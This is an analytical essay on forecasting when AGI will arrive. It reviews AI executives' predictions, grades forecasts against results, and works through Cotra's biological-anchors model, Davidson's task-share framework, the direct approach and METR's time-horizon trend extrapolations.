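A commenter on Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* compared these leaders to the heads of cryptocurrency and tobacco companies, whose views of their own products people don't take at face value. Predicting an early date for AGI helps a company raise money and hire people, so the commenter would treat the leaders' dates as weak evidence. Hassabis gave another reason for caution when he acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

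Commercial interest explains Legg's forecast less well. IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, a Chinese news report, traces his forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 to a blog post from late 2011, before AI companies were racing each other. He made the forecast because he expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades. His number has stayed the same for fifteen years, although its target has changed from human-level AI to "minimal" AGI, which may be easier to reach.

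Leaders of AI companies, unlike outsiders, see new models before release and know what their companies will train next. This should help them most in forecasting the coming months and much less in forecasting three years ahead, because nobody has yet built the models that will matter by then. Forecasting a date for AGI requires judging what a system will still be unable to do, and access to the latest model doesn't settle that. Most of the leaders' forecasts also lack a probability. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029, Hassabis will have been wrong, but nobody will be able to say how wrong, because he has not said how confident he is.

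### Whose forecasts came true

Todd compared forecasts from several groups with what had happened by October 2026. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

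| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
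| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All of the results came in above or ahead of what most forecasters expected. On both benchmarks Todd's own forecast was higher than most, so most other panelists were further off than he was. He ranks the forecasts of superforecasters and the public as the slowest, and those of AI experts as somewhat better. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon. Todd thinks anyone who allowed six to eighteen months for what they promised in six would have done well. He chose the measures and is judging his own forecasts along with everyone else's, but he reports that two of his five formal forecasts missed, both because they were much too slow.

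The superforecasters' poor results began earlier. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. Participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all, and language models scored well above their forecasts on three well-known tests. Skill at forecasting geopolitics apparently transfers poorly to a field that changes this fast. The superforecasters may have learned from this. In spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037.

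Some groups have done well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks a set of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and AI reached 72.6%. Their one clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the result was 20 percentage points above the forecast. Their accuracy on FrontierMath is surprising because Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, expected only 32% a year later. The panel could therefore have avoided its error on that test.

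Company leaders' predictions look worse when graded one at a time. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as misses, three of them from company leaders. Elon Musk of xAI expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* puts the share after that period at about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that went into production.

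The fourth miss depends on how the prediction is graded. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. The website counts this as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. But that number measures employment, and part of Hinton's claim was about ability. Hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if a machine read scans better than they did.

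Todd's favourable view of the executives and the website's harsh one differ less than they seem to. A prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the website but nearly right by Todd's standard. The website also selects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and has left out at least one that may have come true. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make the kind of mathematical advance that OpenAI announced in September 2026. Marcus had called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy". Mathematicians have yet to confirm OpenAI's result.

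Todd's correction multiplies a promised six months by between one and three. Applied to Hassabis's two to three years, it would give two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035, but nobody has shown that the correction works for longer forecasts.

### From benchmarks to a date for AGI

Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks have not necessarily underestimated progress toward AGI. Developers can train for a benchmark, and its questions have answers that a program can check. The LEAP definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the one that is hardest for AI. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, found that Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Its author cautions that nobody else has checked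 the results thoroughly. If they hold, these forecasters did not generally underestimate AI progress.

A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that AI has a distance *D* still to cover before AGI and covers *r* of it each year, so that the wait in years is

*D* / *r*

The median expert's forecast of 2050 is 24 years from 2026. Surprisingly good benchmark results suggest that the rate of progress, *r*, is higher than the expert thought. If *r* is twice as high and the distance, *D*, is unchanged, the wait falls to 12 years and the date moves to 2038. But if AI passes a hard test and working life changes little, the test probably covered less of the distance than the expert had assumed. *D* should then increase too, and if it also doubles, the date stays at 2050.

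Todd's comparison contains evidence for both responses. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none, which suggests that a good deal of *D* remains. But the forecasters underestimated AI revenue and the share of work done with AI help, and neither is a test that developers can train for. Companies pay for AI because they expect some use from it. These errors are smaller than those on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so they support a smaller correction in the same direction.

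The panel's forecasts for longer tasks will soon provide a better check. On 8 May 2026, while the eighth round was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success for Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. An eight-hour horizon is fewer than one and a half doublings away, and the experts' median forecast for reaching it was 2030. If AI reaches it in 2027, an expert who still forecasts AGI in 2050 will need to explain what AGI requires beyond the ability to do a working day of software engineering.

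## Forecasts from computing power

Forecasters can estimate when AGI will arrive by dividing the remaining distance by the yearly rate of progress. Most survey respondents and panelists estimate both quantities by judgment, but another group of forecasters measures them in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model. They estimate how much compute human-level AI would need, then work out when a developer could afford it.

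Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known forecast of this kind while working for Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had in mind a rise in the world's economic growth rate from about 3% a year to about 30%. She focused on computing power partly because of the history of the field. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), researchers had proposed many of today's successful algorithms decades earlier, but the algorithms became competitive only when much more computing power was available.

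### From the brain to a training requirement

The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on a finite amount of computation. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because machine-learning designs in 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain. She counted the model's operations per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for text).

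Training takes far more computation than running, because the model has to learn from many examples. Cotra estimated the total as

training compute = *F* × *H* × *N*

where *F* is the computation per subjective second, *H* is the "effective horizon" in subjective seconds and *N* is the number of examples. The effective horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets its answer at once, but a model that runs a company might wait years. Cotra calculated *N* as *K* · *P*^*α*, where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network) and *K* and *α* come from theory and from experience with existing networks. She put *P* at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

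The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, since she found everything from one second to several years plausible. She therefore divided this hypothesis into three, with median horizons of 32 seconds, nearly nine hours and about a year. Nine hours is roughly 3.2 × 10^4 seconds, so with 10^14 examples the medium-horizon version comes to

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

which is Cotra's median for it.

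Researchers disagree about horizons partly because they disagree about how much a model can learn by imitation. Some told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next would account for nearly all the computation needed for training, because the concepts a model acquires that way carry over to other skills with little extra training. Others thought that a model must also practise learning complex skills over months or years. If just 1% of the examples last a year, the average horizon is more than three days, even if all the other examples last a second. Cotra initially favoured this second view but ended up undecided. Models that learned mainly by predicting text have since completed software tasks that take people hours. This is evidence for the shorter horizons, but it isn't conclusive because developers also trained those models with reinforcement learning.

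### The other anchors and their weights

Cotra called her reference points biological anchors. Three of them, including the lifetime anchor, don't start from a brain-sized network of the usual design. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does from birth to the age of about 32, or 10^24 FLOP (10^9 seconds at 10^15 operations per second). Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because machines learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes of reading. She then lowered the probability of any requirement that companies could already afford, reasoning that one of them would probably have built the system. This raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

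The evolution anchor covers the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Since most of it took place in tiny animals, Cotra assumed an average population of 10^21 animals, each performing about 10^4 operations per second, like a nematode worm. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. Under the genome anchor, a transformative model would need only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but would have to learn from examples that each last years.

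| Hypothesis | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's personal judgments. The hypotheses above the medium-horizon row have a combined weight of 35%, or 65% with that row included, so the overall median falls within or close to the medium-horizon hypothesis. For the last row, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

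### From a requirement to a date

Cotra expected three trends to make the required computation affordable. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Developers would spend up to $1 billion on a single training run in 2025, and that budget would double every two and a half years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

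These assumptions give a date for the medium-horizon anchor. In 2025 a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^17 operations, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, it falls from 3 × 10^34 in 2020 to a little under 10^34 in 2025. That is still about 24 million times too much, or 24.5 doublings. Prices, budgets and algorithms together provide

1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/3 ≈ 1.13 doublings a year

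so closing the gap takes about 21.6 years, and the date is 2047. (Epoch AI gives the doubling time for budgets as two years. The budget then reaches its limit in the early 2040s, and the date hardly changes.)

Cotra's full calculation repeats this for the whole range of requirements. It gives an 8% chance that the compute will be affordable by 2030, about 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The chance reaches 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The calculation estimates only when the compute will be affordable, and transformative AI could come earlier or later. Cotra thought the model overestimated the chance in the very near term, when data, testing or regulation might hold developers back, and underestimated it in the long term, when they would probably have found another way to build transformative AI.

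Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median for transformative AI to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons for the change included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence in short-horizon training and the surprising speed of recent progress.

In the same year, the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament predicted several of the quantities that Cotra had used. Hadshar, working with the Institute, put their answers into Cotra's model and got a 20% chance by 2050, less than half of Cotra's figure. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and budgets to double only every 8.4 years. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates showed that some of their forecasts were wrong, even though they made them two years after Cotra made hers. However,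 they expected faster progress in algorithms than she did, and this mattered more than anything else in the model.

### The objection that biology is irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the website LessWrong, expected AI sooner than Cotra did but rejected her whole method. In his view, the amount of computation in a brain or in evolution has no bearing on when people will build AI, because a machine that works differently might need much more or much less. Building AI might also require a new idea. A chart of engine power would not have shown when, between 1900 and 1920, people would become able to build aeroplanes. *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), by Scott Alexander, paraphrases Yudkowsky as predicting that when AGI is two years away, someone will still be publishing estimates that it is thirty years away.

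Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerns assumptions about how developers will build transformative AI that Cotra's report does not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends the method as a way of setting limits on the date. He argues that training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so if it becomes affordable by a certain year, cleverer methods should only make transformative AI arrive sooner. This is a good reply to the point about new ideas, but it gives up the lower limit on the date, because if an undiscovered design could need far less computation than the brain, the biological comparison cannot rule out AGI next year.

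More narrowly, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper for decades, as it had under Moore's law. If the price falls for long enough, almost any amount of computation becomes affordable. He added in passing that the forecast for algorithms was based on a single paper about image recognition, and that Cotra had spent less time on this input than on any other.

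### Which input was wrong

Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He assumes that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and looks for the mistake. He relies on a 2025 check by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's measurements. Both forecasters had been close on spending and the price of computation, and so had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres, but they had left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error by far was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimated a threefold improvement each year.

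Cotra's main evidence of how fast algorithms improve was a study of image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. The study measured how much compute each new design needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on an image test but not on a task that no machine could yet do. Later research suggested faster progress instead, because algorithms improve fastest on tasks at the edge of what AI can do, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

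The medium-horizon example shows how much this matters. In the table below, everything stays the same except the rate at which algorithms improve.

| Assumption about algorithms | Efficiency gain per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every three years | 1.26-fold | 2047 |
| Requirement halves every 16 months, as in the image study | 1.7-fold | 2039 |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | 3-fold | 2033 |

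If the compute also grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025, as Epoch AI's figures imply, the date becomes 2030. Crox got the same year when he put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model.

Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. At the original rates, a requirement ten times larger delays the date by nearly three years, and the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors give dates about twenty years apart. When compute and efficiency together grow 10.7-fold a year, the same increase delays the date by about one year, and the gap between the two anchors' dates shrinks to seven years. Yudkowsky's objection that nobody knows the right requirement therefore weakens the forecast less than it did in 2020, as long as the growth lasts.

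Alexander concludes that Cotra's model was nearly right and that one bad estimate ruined it. This may be too generous. He can check the growth rates against measurements, but he can check the corrected date of 2030 only against current opinion, including his own as a co-author of *AI 2027*, because nobody has yet observed how much compute human-level AI takes. The lifetime anchor does look worse than it did. If the largest training run of 2025 was about as big as Cotra expected, matching it with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^29 FLOP, because algorithms improved threefold a year for five years. That is ten times the anchor's median, yet the world economy isn't growing at 30% a year.

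That definition also means the original forecast has not failed yet. Someone could expect AI to match people in most intellectual work in the early 2030s and still not expect 30% growth until around 2050, because the economy needs time to reorganise. Most people who now call Cotra's date far too late are thinking of an easier milestone than hers.

David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, found a different fault. To judge how far machine-learning systems fell short of the brain in 2020, Cotra compared other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given the same result in 2000 or 2040, so they give no reason to tie the estimate of required computing power to the algorithms of 2020. Yet the model counts algorithmic progress from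 that year. If the estimate fits the algorithms of 2010 instead, the model leaves out ten years of progress.

Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's date, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else until the result sounded reasonable again. The commenter noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events. Alexander replied that she had only one usable study of algorithms, and that rounding its figure the other way would still have given too late a date. The table partly supports him, since the study's own figure gives 2039. But Cotra did have other ways to reach an earlier date, because about five changes in the 2022 revision shortened the timeline and none was simply a higher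 rate for algorithms.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier criticised the model's uncertainty as too narrow. Cotra gave a range for the training requirement but fixed values for the price trend and for algorithms. If she had used ranges for those too, she would have given more weight to very early dates. The published version put less than a 10% chance on timelines as short as those typical today.

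### Davidson's rising share of tasks

Cotra's model has a single threshold above which AI is transformative. In 2023 Davidson replaced this with a gradual scale, in which AI can automate a growing share of tasks as effective compute increases and reaches human level when that share is 100%. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a developer can double it by using twice as many chips or a method that needs half as many operations.

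Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can do 20% of tasks with 10^32 FLOP of effective compute and all of them with 10^36, which is 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra and Davidson expected for these years, that increase takes about seven years. At the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, it takes just under four.

Forecasters can check a gradual scale against events along the way, because AI should be doing a noticeable share of tasks well before it can do them all. The framework can also include the effect of AI doing part of the research on its successors. Including this effect moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But nobody knows how much compute the last tasks need. If the final 5% depend on something that more compute doesn't provide, AI's share of tasks will stop at 95% however fast compute grows.

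### Growth rates that depend on each other

Cotra projected prices, budgets and algorithms separately, but they affect one another. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, better algorithms act like a fall in the price of AI. If AI can easily replace other goods and services, companies will respond by shifting money towards it, and faster algorithmic progress will then speed up the growth of budgets too.

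The connection could also work in reverse. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), researchers need compute for experiments before they can improve their algorithms. If *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* is the compute spent on experiments, then

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) · *E*^*λ*

with *β* and *λ* both positive. The term with *β* means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. When *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* settles into growing at *λ*/*β* times that rate. A developer whose compute grows half as fast will therefore eventually see algorithms improve half as fast as well, and lose progress on both sides at once.

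Such a slowdown must come eventually, because budgets cannot keep growing faster than the economy. If chips get cheaper at the rate Cotra assumed, spending must grow about 2.7-fold a year for compute to grow 3.6-fold. Training-run spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 would then reach Cotra's limit of 1% of American GDP, around $300 billion, by about 2031. The corrected example's date of 2030 falls just before that. If the true requirement is a thousand times larger, much of the remaining growth would have to come after the limit is reached, and the delay would be considerably longer than the three years the fast rate suggests. Early dates from compute models are therefore fairly insensitive to the anchor only if AI arrives before spending reaches the limit.

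The progress gained from a unit of compute also depends on the kind of training. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that current reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less efficient than pretraining, and says that it brought large gains partly because developers had hardly used it before. If that is right, the same spending will bring smaller gains later. The estimate is very rough, but it points to a risk in assuming that any single growth rate will continue when training methods change.

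Sarma and colleagues find that compute-based models now give central dates in the 2030s. They recommend that independent researchers test the models' assumptions as rigorously as others test climate and economic models. The error over algorithms is a good reason to do so, because a critic had pointed out the weak input years before anyone measured its effect on the forecasts.

### The direct approach

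In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a "direct approach" that leaves biology out of the calculation. It estimates how much compute a language model needs to write text that cannot be told from an expert's. A model that could do this over a long enough passage could do the expert's written work, because it would have to imitate the substance of the writing as well as the style. For example, if nobody could distinguish a model's scientific papers from those of good scientists, the model's papers would have to contain sound results about as often, since a higher rate of mistakes would give the model away.

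The pretraining penalty shows how close a model is to this standard. Even a perfect predictor would incur some penalty, because writers are partly unpredictable. The excess error is whatever the model incurs beyond that minimum. For each token (a word or part of a word), it is the average of

ln(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the expert would write that token next and *q* is the probability that the model would. The unit is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

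Now imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and has to decide who wrote a passage. The judge starts at even odds. Each token changes the logarithm of the odds that the expert wrote it by ln(*p*/*q*), so if the expert did write it and the excess error is 0.01 nats per token, the logarithm rises by 0.01 per token on average. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the judge needs about

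ln 9 / 0.01 ≈ 220 tokens

which is roughly 165 words. Halving the error to 0.005 doubles the length to 440 tokens. A judge who wants 99% confidence has to read about 460 tokens at the original error, since ln 99 is about 4.6.

To get from here to a date, a forecaster needs a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that gives a model's error for each amount of compute. Estimates that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 imply that the excess error falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.15. Halving it then takes

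2^(1/0.15) ≈ 100 times the compute

At the measured growth of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute increases a hundredfold in about two years. If the error starts at 0.01, an illustrative figure not measured from any current model, halving it five times would lengthen the passage from 220 tokens to about 7,000, enough for a short scientific paper. This would take about ten years at the measured rate, or eighteen if effective compute grew only 3.6-fold a year.

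Barnett and Besiroglu call their result an upper bound on the compute required, because passing the test is sufficient for doing the work but not necessary. A model with a few favourite phrases is easy to recognise but may still write excellent reports. Human readers need much longer passages than an ideal judge to tell the difference, because the judge would also use tiny statistical clues that no employer would notice or care about. Developers also don't have to rely on imitation, since reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may give a model an expert's ability while its prose remains obviously a machine's. Hadshar quotes Epoch AI's definition of the milestone as "human level performance on a transformative task", and any of these routes might reach it with less compute than perfect imitation takes.

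The bound is weaker than it looks if mistakes are rare but serious. An average error of 0.01 nats could come from a model that matches the expert exactly on 999 tokens out of 1,000 and is wrong by 10 nats on the remaining one, giving the right token about one 22,000th of the probability it should. In a proof, that token may belong to a step that the whole proof depends on. A passage of 220 tokens would usually not contain such an error, but a whole paper probably would. The test must therefore cover a passage as long as the work itself, and it must measure the error on experts' writing, not ordinary web text. Even then, the finished paper leaves out the failed experiments and discarded drafts behind it, and a model may need to do that work too in order to produce new results.

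A perfect imitator of an expert's written work would be as useful for that work as the expert, whatever went on inside it. Under the direct approach, a critic who says AI only imitates can accept this and still expect a late date, but only by arguing that the excess error will stop falling while the passages AI can write indistinguishably from an expert are still short. Perhaps predicting experts any better requires the ability behind their writing, and training on text does not supply it.

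## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete

METR measures AI on the work itself, whereas forecasts from computing power depend on a guess about how much compute human-level work requires. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. These horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and forecasters extend the trend to a length they consider equivalent to human-level work.

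A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can keep working. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person 30 seconds or less. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, including looking up a fact on Wikipedia (one minute) and inferring data-conversion rules from examples, then writing a program to apply them (56 minutes). The other seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every attempt.

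METR obtained the human times by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average but didn't know the particular project. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so one attempt of an hour and another of four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no usable human time for a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length.

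Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Setting the probability to 0.8 instead gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours therefore has an 80% horizon of one hour if *β* is 1, but only 24 minutes if *β* is 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

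### The measurements so far

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and published new estimates as Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The first five rows below come from those estimates. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last row comes from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Dates are model release dates, except in the last two rows, which give the month METR published its result.

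| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
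| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The first five rows predate a correction to METR's software, which had included a penalty on steep curves that made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. In March, METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size equals less than six weeks of progress.

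The measured growth rate depends on the starting year. Horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024, though the last figure is based on few models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, links the faster growth to reinforcement learning. It predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly.

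The faster rates may also partly reflect easy gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which would make the doubling times measured from 2023 and 2024 too short to predict later progress. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential, and they find that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take once tasks are longer than 30 minutes.

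Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's task suite could measure, and METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

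These results fit the faster trend. If task length doubles every four months, 16 hours in May becomes 32 hours in September and 45 in November. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches only 29 hours by November. The comparison is rough, because the task suites differ and 16 hours was a minimum.

### From a horizon to a date

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster chooses a target length and counts the doublings needed to reach it:

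doublings = log₂(target length / current horizon)

Kwa and colleagues chose a working month of 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7. The dates below count from May 2026, when METR published the 16-hour result.

| Target | One doubling every 4 months | One doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month | 14 months (July 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
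| Working year | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |

The earliest and latest dates are almost three years apart, although all four start from the same measurement. Requiring a higher success rate makes the dates later. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, which is 5.7 doublings short of a working month. At the faster rate, the 80% horizon would reach a month in April 2028.

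METR's measurements don't determine which task length to use as the target. Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a month. The first is the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that a system would surpass humans at founding companies and making scientific discoveries if it could outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task. The second is that new employees start to become useful after roughly a month. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect human-level AI late should reconsider if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that a software engineer's real job may include overseeing projects that last months or years.

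A longer target is also harder to interpret. One of the horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) in January that most projects lasting months require people to work together, while every task in the suite is self-contained. A three-year horizon might mean that AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. He also thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, in which case the doublings must eventually come faster and faster. In the AI Futures Project's model, the date for an Automated Coder can range from 2028 to 2050 depending on what is assumed about this acceleration.

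Human-level AI must also do more than write software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that require looking at a screen than on software tasks, which is a lag of 21 to 27 months if horizons double every four months. AI cannot reach a milestone as broad as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI until it has all the skills required, including the slowest to develop.

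### Long tasks and estimated human times

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those, so a few tasks can change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks that are public online, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of published research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

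The estimated horizon also depends on the type of curve fitted to the results. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% success rate at a shorter task length. *How to game the METR plot* describes a related problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved nearly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four, so a smooth curve fitted its results badly.

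METR's main reply is that forecasts depend more on the growth rate than on any one model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the growth rate should be roughly right. A tenfold error in the horizon would shift a forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate. This reply is weaker if the errors are concentrated in the long tasks. METR's Tom Cunningham has noted that consistently wrong estimates of how long those tasks take could give a false picture of how much progress sped up in 2025.

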